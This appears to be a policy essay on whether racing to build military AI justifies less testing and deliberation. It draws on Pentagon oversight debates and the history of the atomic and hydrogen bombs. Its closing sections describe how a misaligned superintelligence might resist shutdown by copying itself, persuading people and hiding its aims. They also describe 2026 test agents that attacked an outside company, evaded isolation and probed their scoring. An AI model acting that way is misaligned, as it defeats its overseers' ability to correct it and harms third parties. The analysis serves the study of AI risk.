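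Under its charter, the task force must review how the government learns of hacks, breaches and other AI incidents, and recommend better responses using existing legal powers. Officials said it would leave the management of risk mainly to industry, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Hegseth is a member, and Emil Michael, a vice chair, is also responsible for the Pentagon board that can waive testing rules to speed up AI. His knowledge of where reviews cause delays could be valuable, but he is poorly placed to judge whether the waivers have gone too far.

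Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high" and that leading would help the country deal with the risks of AI. As Aschenbrenner recognised, a lead can help with those risks only if the government uses some of it for testing. The force's report could make such testing more likely by specifying which findings would justify a delay. Clayton can extend the force's work or pass it to a permanent agency, so there may be no final answer in February.

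### Congress and the defence bill

Congress directed DOT&E to report within 60 days of the 2026 budget law on how the reorganisation affected testing, but by May 2026 the office had missed the deadline. Congress can repair or extend the Pentagon's checks through the annual defence policy bill. GAO made no formal recommendations in June but suggested that lawmakers consider giving DOT&E explicit authority over middle-tier programmes, restoring its deputies' rank, and creating a test-data archive that doesn't depend on a contractor.

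The House passed its version of the 2027 defence policy bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The bill would create a programme to identify, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. When Hegseth ordered his AI office to measure speed and usage, he did not include a count of failures, which this programme would supply. The version that left committee in June combined the programme with a framework for deploying models rapidly, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The combination is reasonable because quick reports of failure are more valuable when models are fielded faster.

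Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, compares the House and Senate versions and sees lawmakers in both chambers trying to check the Pentagon's power over policy. She also finds that lawmakers still broadly support innovation and worry that the department hasn't used the flexibility they have already given it. If they are right, some of the department's delays come from its own management rather than from outside rules.

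The Senate had more trouble passing a bill. A motion to begin debate failed on 14 July, with 50 votes in favour and 46 against, because it needed 60. Democrats objected to the bill's cost and to Trump's military actions involving Iran. On 21 September Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons complained in a letter that agencies had put adopting and experimenting with AI ahead of governing it effectively. A separate bill to fund the department was still a committee draft in mid-November (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

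The Pentagon was also preparing to act without new legislation. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programmes, and he wanted it to have some of an armed service's powers. The Senate committee's bill would allow such a command, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. On 30 November, the officials setting it up told commanders that it should reach its first working capability by 1 October 2027. They wrote that if Congress did not legislate, Hegseth could "delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

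Delegation might save months, but Congress would lose a chance to decide who tests the drones the command buys. The officials set 31 December as the deadline for consulting Congress about the command's powers. The Congress elected in November takes office three days later, and any bill the current Congress has not passed by then will lapse.

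## Who decides whether to build and use the technology

Review includes political deliberation as well as testing, and supporters of the fourth premise can argue that debating whether to have a weapon also takes time in a race. American leaders made two such choices about nuclear weapons within a decade. Between 1941 and 1945, a few officials decided to build the atomic bomb and then to use it. In January 1950, President Truman decided to develop the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion and can be a thousand times as powerful. Both times the government kept the question secret from nearly everyone, but when it considered the hydrogen bomb in 1949, it had a standing body of advisers who objected in writing before the main work began.

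### Congress and the atomic bomb

In October 1941 Roosevelt limited discussion of atomic policy to himself and five others: Vice President Henry Wallace, Henry Stimson, General George Marshall, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Two months later they turned the research into an all-out effort. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* describes a meeting on 18 December at which Conant explained the new policy amid "enthusiasm and urgency". The president had already decided to try to build a bomb, so the scientists there discussed how to do it.

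Most members of Congress did not know they were funding the atomic bomb. The War Department hid the money under headings such as "Expediting Production". By 1944 the sums were too large to hide from everyone, so Stimson and his colleagues briefed three House leaders in February and four senators in June, who agreed to get the money approved without telling their colleagues what it was for. According to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, only seven or eight lawmakers knew about a secret $800 million.

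As a senator, Truman chaired a committee that investigated waste in war contracts. In June 1943 it began asking about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, where the Army was building the Hanford plutonium plants. General Groves had Stimson ask Truman to leave the site alone. Truman agreed, on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility, according to OSTI's *Harry Truman*, a short profile from the Energy Department's information office. The committee later asked to visit Pasco, and the War Department refused. Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, recorded the refusal in a memo. He also described talking Congressman Albert Engel, who had heard stories of waste, out of an inspection "at least for the time being". Truman got his first full briefing on the bomb on 25 April 1945, 13 days after he became president.

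The War Department had good reasons for secrecy. A public hearing on Hanford might have revealed what the Americans were doing to Germany, which, as far as anyone knew in 1943, might have been close behind. The department could still have shown the plants in confidence to a few members of Truman's committee, but it chose to answer for the project later.

Nobody seems to have intended it, but that choice gave officials a reason to finish the bomb and use it, because they feared Congress's anger if the project failed. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the office coordinating the war economy, warned Roosevelt that spending on the project was approaching $2 billion and that Congress would investigate relentlessly if it failed. The physicist Leo Szilard met Byrnes that May and recalled him asking how the government could get Congress to fund atomic research after the war if it had no results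 to show for the money already spent. Historians disagree about how much this fear mattered, but it gave Congress influence over the project at the worst moment. Regular oversight from 1943 would have spread that pressure over two years and might have made failure easier to admit.

### The Interim Committee

In May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy during and after the war. He chaired it, and George Harrison, an insurance executive on his staff, was his deputy. The other members were Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton, Ralph Bard of the Navy Department, William Clayton of the State Department, and Byrnes as Truman's personal representative. Four scientists advised them: Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Karl's brother Arthur Compton. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history, the committee also met on 1 June with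 executives from four companies that had worked on the bomb. The committee included no serving member of Congress, and several of its members and all four scientific advisers had spent years on the project.

The committee mostly took for granted that the United States would use the bomb. Over lunch on 31 May some of those present discussed a harmless demonstration first, but thought it might fail or leave the Japanese government unmoved. The next day the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Bard, the only member to dissent, changed his mind later that month and proposed giving Japan a few days' notice.

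### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

Arthur Compton briefed scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory on these discussions on 2 June. One of them was James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate. When Franck joined the project in 1942, he had made Compton promise that he could put his views to someone at the highest level if the United States got the bomb first.

Nine days after the briefing, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report* against a surprise attack on Japan. They reasoned that other countries already understood the physics, so an American monopoly would last only a few years. After that, the United States would be unusually vulnerable because so much of its population and industry was in a few big cities. Only international control could prevent an arms race, and it required trust, which a country would struggle to win after secretly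 developing such a weapon and dropping it without warning. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of observers from many countries. If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States might then use it, with international support.

Franck's group also argued that if international control was hopeless and a race was coming anyway, the United States should delay the race and use the time to extend its lead. Stalin's crash programme did follow Hiroshima, which supports the group's prediction that using the bomb would set off the race. But Soviet spies had already told him about the American bomb, so a delay might have gained less than the group hoped.

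Franck and Compton took the report to Washington on 12 June and left it with Harrison because Stimson was away. Compton added a note objecting that the group had said too little about the lives a quick victory would save, and arguing that the world might not understand the danger unless the bomb was used in the war. Harrison asked the four scientific advisers about a demonstration, and they replied on 16 June that they could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war. Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on nuclear policy, concludes that Stimson and his advisers found the Franck group's recommendations unpersuasive. Compton had more or less honoured the right to be heard that Franck had secured, but nobody had promised Franck an answer from the people who would decide.

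In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, dated 17 July, the day after the first bomb test, Szilard (1945) and 69 colleagues wrote that they had worked on the bomb because they feared Germany would build one, and that this danger was over. They asked Truman not to use it unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, they asked him to consider the moral responsibility involved, because the first country to use such a weapon might open an age of devastation on an unimaginable scale.

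The petition had to go up the chain of command. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves disliked Szilard and did not send it to Stimson's office until August, after the Army had sent the order to drop the bombs, dated 25 July. An assistant in his office filed the petition as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before Hiroshima, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

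The petition probably would not have changed Truman's mind. His senior advisers wanted to use the bomb, and even the Chicago scientists were divided. In a poll of 150 of them that July, 69 favoured a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, 39 favoured a demonstration in the United States before any full use, and 23 wanted the bomb used in whatever way was most effective militarily. Only 19 opposed any military use, and 16 of those still wanted a public demonstration. Even so, the general who ran the programme controlled whether the president heard from its critics, and he had strong reasons to want the matter closed.

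### The argument over the hydrogen bomb

After the war Congress put atomic energy under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission with five members, and gave it a General Advisory Committee of scientists and engineers. Congress also created its own Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. These bodies faced their hardest question in the autumn of 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test ended the American monopoly. Edward Teller, a physicist who had been promoting the hydrogen bomb for years, thought the right response was a crash programme to build it. Lawrence and another physicist, Luis Alvarez, joined him. So did Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, who wrote to his colleagues on 5 October that it was time for "a quantum jump".

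The advisers met on 29 and 30 October, with Oppenheimer as chairman. They wanted more fission bombs, better battlefield atomic weapons and a test of small fusion reactions. But none of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority programme for the hydrogen bomb, which they called the "super". The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years, but only an actual explosion would show whether a design worked.

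The eight disagreed about what the United States should promise.

- Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build it. There was no limit to the size of such a bomb, so it might become "a weapon of genocide". If the Soviet Union built one and used it, American atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. American restraint might also set an example.
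- Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" but made their proposal conditional. The United States would invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. The pledge would need no inspectors, because another country's test would very probably be detectable from abroad.

The commissioners then split three to two. Lilienthal (1949) sent both views to the White House on 9 November in *The Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission to President Truman*. He, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed development "at this time". Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about controls and go ahead if that failed. Smyth, who had written the official report on the atomic bomb, added that a decision not to build was easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed.

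Strauss (1949) disputed this two weeks later in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*. If the United States renounced the bomb and changed its mind during a crisis, he wrote, other countries might take the reversal as a sign of hostile intent. He also thought the Soviet leaders wouldn't believe a renunciation or imitate it, and that they might already be well on the way to their own bomb. Strauss had a point that public promises are damaging to break, but Smyth had tried to avoid that problem by leaving the decision open to early review and not tying it to any treaty.

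The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) were more cautious than Strauss about the programme. They wanted to find out whether a fusion explosion was feasible, but did not call for a crash effort. They were still emphatic that a Soviet hydrogen bomb without an American one would be "intolerable", and that American restraint would not stop the Soviet Union from building one.

Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and was Congress's main voice on the issue, also favoured building the hydrogen bomb. In a letter to Truman, *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to President Truman*, he accused opponents of inconsistency for calling the weapon uniquely terrible while doubting its military value. He calculated that it would take about 143 atomic bombs to match one bomb big enough to destroy 1,000 square miles. But a bomb can be uniquely dangerous to civilians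 and still have few military uses if few targets are large enough to need it, and even Moscow covered only about 120 square miles. McMahon answered that the bomb could also be used against fleets, armies and scattered airfields, and that a surprise attack with a few such weapons might cripple the victim's ability to retaliate.

Unlike the Joint Chiefs, who wanted to keep the whole subject secret, McMahon also wanted Truman to tell the public and address the United Nations. The opponents wanted a public statement too. The commissioners had told Truman that the basic principles were so well known that a general discussion would reveal no secrets.

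### The decision

Truman kept the question secret anyway. He appointed Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Lilienthal to advise him, but the three met only twice before reporting. According to an account from Oxford University Press, Johnson bypassed the other two and sent the Joint Chiefs' paper directly to Truman. By 19 January Truman thought the paper "made good sense". When the three came to see him on 31 January, he approved their recommendation in seven minutes.

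Truman (1950) issued his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* three months after the scientists' report and just over four months after he announced the Soviet test. The statement was mild. In it, he said he had told the commission to "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

The original plan separated finding out whether the hydrogen bomb would work from deciding whether to build it. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that Acheson removed a paragraph leaving the decision on development for later, as a concession to Louis Johnson. This left a broad study of strategy. Under the terms of reference in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the study was to consider whether a feasibility programme "prejudges the more fundamental decisions",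 including whether to stockpile the weapon. It was finished in April 1950, a month after Truman ordered an all-out effort.

Bundy thought that Truman chose correctly between the two options in front of him but should have had a third, a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. Such a ban would have allowed theoretical work to continue and needed no inspectors on Soviet soil, because the instruments that had detected the first Soviet atomic bomb could also have detected a violation. Fermi and Rabi had suggested something similar. Bundy overstates slightly when he writes that nobody presented such alternatives to the president, since Lilienthal's memorandum summarised their proposed pledge in one sentence and enclosed the scientists' report. But nobody asked Fermi or Rabi to develop the proposal, and no official studied it. Stalin might well have refused, but Truman could still have built the bomb after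 a delay of some months.

### What waiting would have cost

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, tries to work out what would have happened if Truman had followed his scientific advisers. He assumes that the Soviet Union would have gone ahead regardless. In his scenario, the United States would have continued with fission bombs and small fusion experiments, then begun its own crash programme after the Soviet test of August 1953. That test involved some fusion but yielded only a few hundred kilotons, at most about the same as a 500-kiloton fission bomb the Americans had tested the year before.

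| | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In York's worst plausible case, the American test might have come between two months before the Soviet one and five months after it. He thought this gap would have mattered little, because building a large stock of bombs takes years after a first test, and the United States had more factories and many more atomic bombs. In his most probable case, the Soviet Union would have taken longer, since no American explosion would have shown that a much bigger bomb was possible. He also thought the delay had a small chance of allowing Eisenhower and Khrushchev to agree on limits.

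York's estimate relies on hindsight. Truman didn't know how far the Soviet Union had got, and American analysts had just misjudged the timing of its atomic bomb by nearly four years. York also assumes that American scientists would have found the crucial design about as quickly after a later start, but the timing of such a discovery can't be predicted. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found the design in 1951 while preparing a fusion test that the government had added because of the Soviet bomb. York replies that better computers would have helped by 1953.

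One of York's reasons for expecting a Soviet delay now looks weaker. He suggested that fallout from the American test might have given Soviet scientists useful clues, but Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet bomb, recalled that a chemist accidentally poured their samples away. Sakharov also thought Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. That view undermines the majority's hope of leading by example, but York's calculation didn't depend on that hope.

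Bundy accepted York's technical case but objected that a president who had renounced the hydrogen bomb would have suffered enormous political damage if the Soviet Union had then appeared to be first. That would have hurt Truman and perhaps the country's confidence, but it is different from the military disaster that Strauss predicted. Bundy's objection also applies mainly to an unconditional renunciation. A president who had offered a joint pledge, and resumed work when the other side refused or broke it, would have been much easier to defend.

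### Should the executive decide alone in an emergency?

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that courts and legislatures should defer to the executive in emergencies, when speed and secrecy matter most. They reason that judges and legislators have less information and act more slowly, so their intervention is likely to make decisions worse. Critics say frightened governments overreact. Posner and Vermeule answer that fear affects judges and legislators too, and can make people pay proper attention to a threat. They wrote mainly about detention, surveillance and similar measures, but the same reasoning supports letting a president start a weapons programme in secret.

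In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), the Harvard literary scholar Elaine Scarry rejects the idea that an emergency leaves no time to think. She argues that people act well under pressure when they have done much of the thinking beforehand. Someone trained in resuscitation can act within seconds because doctors worked out the steps years earlier. Scarry regards the constitutional requirement that Congress declare war as similar preparation, and thinks leaders use the language of emergency to bypass it.

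Posner and Vermeule's argument fits the decision to build the atomic bomb fairly well. A debate in Congress in 1941 would have revealed the project, and if Germany was ahead, the time already lost to slow committees was a serious worry. The argument fits the decision to use the bomb less well, because deferring to the president makes sense if he has the best information, and Truman never saw a petition addressed to him. In practice, deferring to him meant deferring to Groves and a few others who chose what he saw.

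The hydrogen bomb decision fits Posner and Vermeule's argument worst. The commissioners thought development would take at least three years, so a few more weeks of discussion would have made little difference, and they had told Truman that public discussion was safe. Deciding early mainly freed him from public pressure. Posner and Vermeule could fairly reply that an open debate would probably have produced the same decision, or a more aggressive one, given McMahon's views. That seems right about building the bomb, but an open debate might still have brought the idea of a test ban to someone able to develop it.

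The advisers of 1949 are good evidence for Scarry's argument that preparation saves time. Because Congress had set up their committee in advance, with access to secret information, they could produce a detailed report in a weekend. But preparation gave them no power beyond advising. The atomic bomb is a harder test of the argument. In a secret agreement at Quebec in August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill promised that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. This was a real veto, arranged two years in advance. Britain gave its consent on 4 July 1945, and Churchill later wrote that whether to use the bomb had never been an issue. Scarry might object that a promise between two leaders is no substitute for a vote by elected representatives. Still, the Quebec agreement suggests that people who hold a veto may treat it as a formality when they have helped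 to build what they are supposed to judge.

### A decision point that binds

Scientists' objections to using the atomic bomb came too late in 1945. Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos the previous December had changed nothing. Franck's group wrote its report five weeks before the first test, when the government had spent most of the project's $2 billion and aircrews were already training to drop the bomb. Szilard's petition came three weeks before Hiroshima. By then, if officials had decided against using the bomb, they would have had to explain why they had built it.

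Opponents of the hydrogen bomb raised their objections before the big spending began, but they failed to stop the programme. In 1952, Vannevar Bush privately urged Acheson to seek an agreement before the first full test, because a ban would be much harder to negotiate once one side had a working bomb. Acheson thought the plan already had too much momentum to stop, and nobody put Bush's idea to Truman.

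An early decision point should come before a step that is expensive or hard to undo. Officials should define that step in advance, not just set a date, so that nobody can argue later that the moment has passed or not yet arrived. For an AI project, the step might be the start of the largest training run, or the point at which a system begins to do AI research with little human help. The programme must also stop there unless someone approves the next stage. If it continues unless someone objects, its managers can get their way by delaying the discussion. Truman's advisers did this in effect when they dropped the paragraph reserving the decision on development.

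Congress could enforce such a stop by funding one stage at a time. Some members and staff would need clearance to see the evidence. That access came too late in 1944, and today's lawmakers have struggled even to get a report on the Pentagon's testing cuts on time. Dissenting scientists would need a way to reach those members without going through the programme's managers. Someone outside the programme should also be assigned to work out the best alternative to going ahead, because in 1949 officials wrote long papers for and against the hydrogen bomb but none on the Fermi–Rabi pledge.

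Deliberation might cause little delay. The hydrogen bomb debate took about four months, during which Los Alamos continued its theoretical work. The United States tested a superbomb three years before the Soviet Union, so another four months of deliberation would have taken up at most a ninth of that lead. Truman couldn't have known in January 1950 how long the lead would be, and a government with a lead of only a few months would have to decide faster. It could do much of the work well before the decision and keep the final debate to weeks.

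## Irreversible outcomes and the value of waiting

How long a government should wait depends partly on whether it could undo the mistake it wants to avoid. The fifth premise of the argument from urgency, that coming second would be worse than the errors of haste, is easy to accept when those errors are inaccurate guns or wasted factories, but much harder to accept when an error might be permanent. Defeat might be permanent too, so irreversibility doesn't automatically favour caution.

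### Severe and irreversible harm

The severity of an event is how much harm it does, and an event is irreversible if people cannot restore what they had before. The Second World War destroyed most of Warsaw, and the city's residents rebuilt it but could not bring back the dead. The extinction of an obscure beetle is just as permanent, although few people would notice it.

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, since someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets that afternoon back. He thinks people who worry about irreversible harm usually mean something more specific. They may mean a loss of flexibility, where a step taken today removes choices that people would want once they knew more. Or they may mean the loss of something, such as a species, that isn't infinitely valuable but has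 no real substitute, including money.

A permanent loss of human control over AI would fit both descriptions. Economists have mostly studied the loss of flexibility, which is easier to put into numbers.

### Option value

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop wild land when its value in its natural state is not yet known. A government that waits can still build next year, but it can't get the wilderness back once it has built. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) studied a similar choice about a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He found that a planner who replaces each uncertain outcome with its average will make irreversible choices too often, even if the planner is not averse to risk.

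The planner overlooks option value, which is what people gain by delaying an irreversible choice until they know more. Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value to distinguish it from an older idea. The OECD explains that it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that the same mathematics applies to a company deciding when to build a factory. Fisher stresses that waiting has value only because the company learns something in the meantime.

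Suppose a new AI system has an 80% chance of being good and a 20% chance of being bad. Fielding a good system is worth 100, and fielding a bad one does 300 worth of harm. Waiting a year loses 15 and reveals which it is. The numbers are illustrative, and the units are arbitrary.

| Choice | If good (80%) | If bad (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field now | 100 | −300 | 20 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | 85 | −15 | 65 |
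| Wait, learn nothing, then field | 85 | −315 | 5 |
| Field now, with withdrawal possible | 100 | −20 | 76 |

Fielding the system now looks worthwhile, with a value of 20, but waiting is worth 65 because the government would field the system a year later and only if it proved good.

If B is the benefit of fielding, and not fielding is worth 0, the option value is

E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0) = 80 − 20 = 60.

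The first term is the average result of choosing after the facts are known, and the second is the best result of choosing without them. The difference can't be negative, because someone who knows the facts can still make the choice they would have made without them. Here it equals the 20% chance that the system is bad multiplied by the loss of 300 if it is.

Waiting can still be the wrong choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, correct another economist for confusing option value with the net benefit of waiting, which can be negative. In the example, waiting gains 60 in option value and loses 15 through delay, for a net benefit of 45. If a year's delay lost 70 instead, the option value would still be 60, but the government should field the system at once. Arrow and Fisher had already said that an irreversible action may be worth taking. The prospect of learning more is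 a reason to wait when the choice is all-or-nothing, but it doesn't always justify building less when a government can choose how much to build.

The last row of the table keeps the 20% chance of a bad system but assumes the government can withdraw it after losing only 20. Fielding now is then worth 76, more than waiting, so the choice depends heavily on whether the damage can be stopped early. This is the strongest argument for Hegseth's approach of fielding AI early, provided that users notice the faults in time.

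### When losing is permanent too

A supporter of urgency will object that the example has no rival. Suppose a rival has probability q of winning the race during the year of waiting, which would cause a loss of 200 and remove the expected gain of 80. Waiting is then worth 65 − 280q. Fielding now is worth 20, so waiting is better only if q is below about 16%.

That is a low threshold. A government that sees a one-in-five chance of losing within the year should field the system immediately, despite a 20% chance that it is bad. (The calculation does favour haste in one respect, since it assumes that fielding now removes all danger from the rival.)

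The loss of 200 represents a lasting defeat. If the rival's advantage were only temporary and the loss were 50, waiting would be better whenever q was below about 35%, so the choice also depends on how long a lead lasts.

Sunstein describes the same difficulty in climate policy. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so a government that chooses to "wait and learn" may be making an irreversible choice. He calls the alternative "act, then learn". Both sides of the AI debate can appeal to irreversibility, since delay could permanently give up the lead and fielding could permanently give up control. In 1949 Henry Smyth argued that a decision against the hydrogen bomb would be easier to reverse than a decision to build it, which was true as long as the Soviet Union didn't gain anything decisive in the meantime.

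Each side has to show that the outcome it fears is both likely and permanent. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, include a stable global dictatorship among the lasting catastrophes that AI could cause. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, yet they rate the risk of a bad permanent order as moderate even under a halt. They rate it as high under an American national project that races for control of AI, since the winners could impose such an order.

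### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The Manhattan Project's scientists had to consider a mistake that could never have been undone. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller suggested to a small group of physicists at Berkeley that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the reaction would spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, thought this serious enough to tell Arthur Compton in person.

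Compton had warned weeks earlier that Germany might get the bomb first. He still thought it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending the human race, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. A Nazi victory would still leave people who might one day overthrow the regime.

Hans Bethe, another physicist in the group, soon found that Teller had overlooked how quickly hot air loses energy as radiation. Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos. Bethe recalled in 1991 that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible", as quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*.

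Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the calculation in August 1946, a year after the first bombs. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a patch of hot air with the energy that radiation would carry away, using deliberately over-pessimistic assumptions about nitrogen. The radiation losses exceeded the fusion gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at an extreme temperature, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. No bomb then under consideration could get the air that hot, and a further effect would have increased the losses. They still thought more work was highly desirable, because the argument was complicated and rested on little experimental data.

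The "three in a million" figure comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been greater than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe later rejected the figure, saying that ignition had never been possible. The 1946 report gives no such probability, so Compton may have been remembering a limit he had in mind, or Buck may have misunderstood him.

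Even as a limit, the figure implies extraordinary caution. If the bomb raised the chance of victory by ten percentage points, refusing a risk above three in a million would mean a k of about 33,000. In the earlier example, haste was favoured only if k was below 2.5.

By the time of the first test, the physicists at Los Alamos were confident that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Enrico Fermi offered bets on whether the explosion would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world, and his colleagues took this as a joke. But the flash lasted longer than James Conant had expected, and for an instant he thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

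A calculation like this one can be wrong. Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but one in 10,000 reports of similar quality contains a serious mistake, and in those cases the true risk is one in a hundred. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. Independent checking can reduce that part of the risk, but making the same calculation more precise can't.

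### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers had predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, but it produced 15.

The designers misjudged the fuel, which contained two kinds of lithium. They knew that lithium-6 would produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, but assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium, would contribute almost nothing. The fast neutrons in the explosion broke up the lithium-7 as well, which made more tritium and left a neutron free to cause further reactions.

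Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands to the east and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator died that September. The winds were partly responsible, but the unexpected yield made the fallout much worse. The people of Rongelap returned home in 1957 and left again in 1985 because they feared contamination.

Many of the same institutions and some of the same people produced both calculations. The physicists who studied the atmosphere were looking for a limit, so they exaggerated every effect that might help the reaction spread. The designers of Bravo wanted a realistic estimate, and one wrong assumption made it far too low. Because an estimate can fail this way, a limit is more useful when the outcome would be irreversible.

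The damage from Bravo was still limited. The reaction stopped when its fuel was spent, and the Americans greatly enlarged the danger zone for the remaining tests. The lasting harm fell on the fishermen and the islanders, who had no say in the test. To officials in Washington, the mistake seemed like one the programme could correct.

Waiting also might not have helped. Physicists could have measured more carefully how lithium-7 behaved when fast neutrons struck it, but they would have needed a reason to doubt their assumption. An extra year spent refining the rest of the design would probably have left the error in place.

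### Why a loss of control might be permanent

The fire Teller feared would have spread without anyone's help, and a sufficiently capable AI system might be equally hard to stop if its aims differed from those of its developers. People would try to correct it or switch it off. Because this would interfere with almost any aim it had, the system would have reason to prevent them, and it would be capable enough to do so.

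Rendall and colleagues describe several ways a superintelligence might avoid being stopped. It could spread copies of itself, persuade people to leave it running, or gain bargaining power by getting into critical systems. It might also offer help to a weak government with much to gain. They think the only chance to stop such a system would be before it became superintelligent.

The system might do harm as a by-product, for instance by using resources that people need, even if it were neither conscious nor hostile. Early success wouldn't guarantee safety later. Rendall and colleagues worry that governments would become complacent after aligning one system, much as they have come to assume that nuclear deterrence will keep working because it has worked so far.

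Whether misalignment can be reversed depends on how capable the system is. A company can shut down a badly behaved chatbot today, so misalignment in a weak system resembles a product fault. It becomes permanent only in a system that can stop people from fixing it. Nobody knows how capable a system must be to do that, and developers might reach that level without noticing, because a system pursuing its own aims would have a reason to hide them.

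Estimates of the danger vary widely. Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon, and they think it would probably mean human extinction. Rendall and colleagues say that none of these scenarios is inevitable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That forecast is about whether some systems will seek power, not whether they could keep it.

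### The agent incidents of 2026

An incident in July 2026 provided some direct evidence. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that current systems will knowingly break rules to get a reward.

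The incident weakens any claim that testing is safe and that danger begins with release. The agents harmed an outside company during a test, and OpenAI did not discover who was responsible until a week after the attack ended, which is a long time if a system can act quickly and copy itself.

The incident is much weaker evidence of a coming loss of control. METR's account describes agents trying to understand a test, not planning to gain lasting power, and OpenAI contained them once it knew what had happened. People who expect AI to escape human control would have predicted incidents like this one, but so would people who expect ordinary security failures that engineers learn to prevent. Better evidence of who is right would be whether such failures become rarer, or harder to detect and stop, as the systems improve.

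### Is the danger too speculative?

Many people think governments shouldn't base policy on a scenario this uncertain. James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, people can't yet conceive of. The argument that humans could lose control of AI also has several steps, and there are no past cases from which to estimate how likely any of them is. Critics of nuclear power, vaccines and genetically modified crops have all warned of catastrophes too, and a government that gave in to every such warning would build very little.

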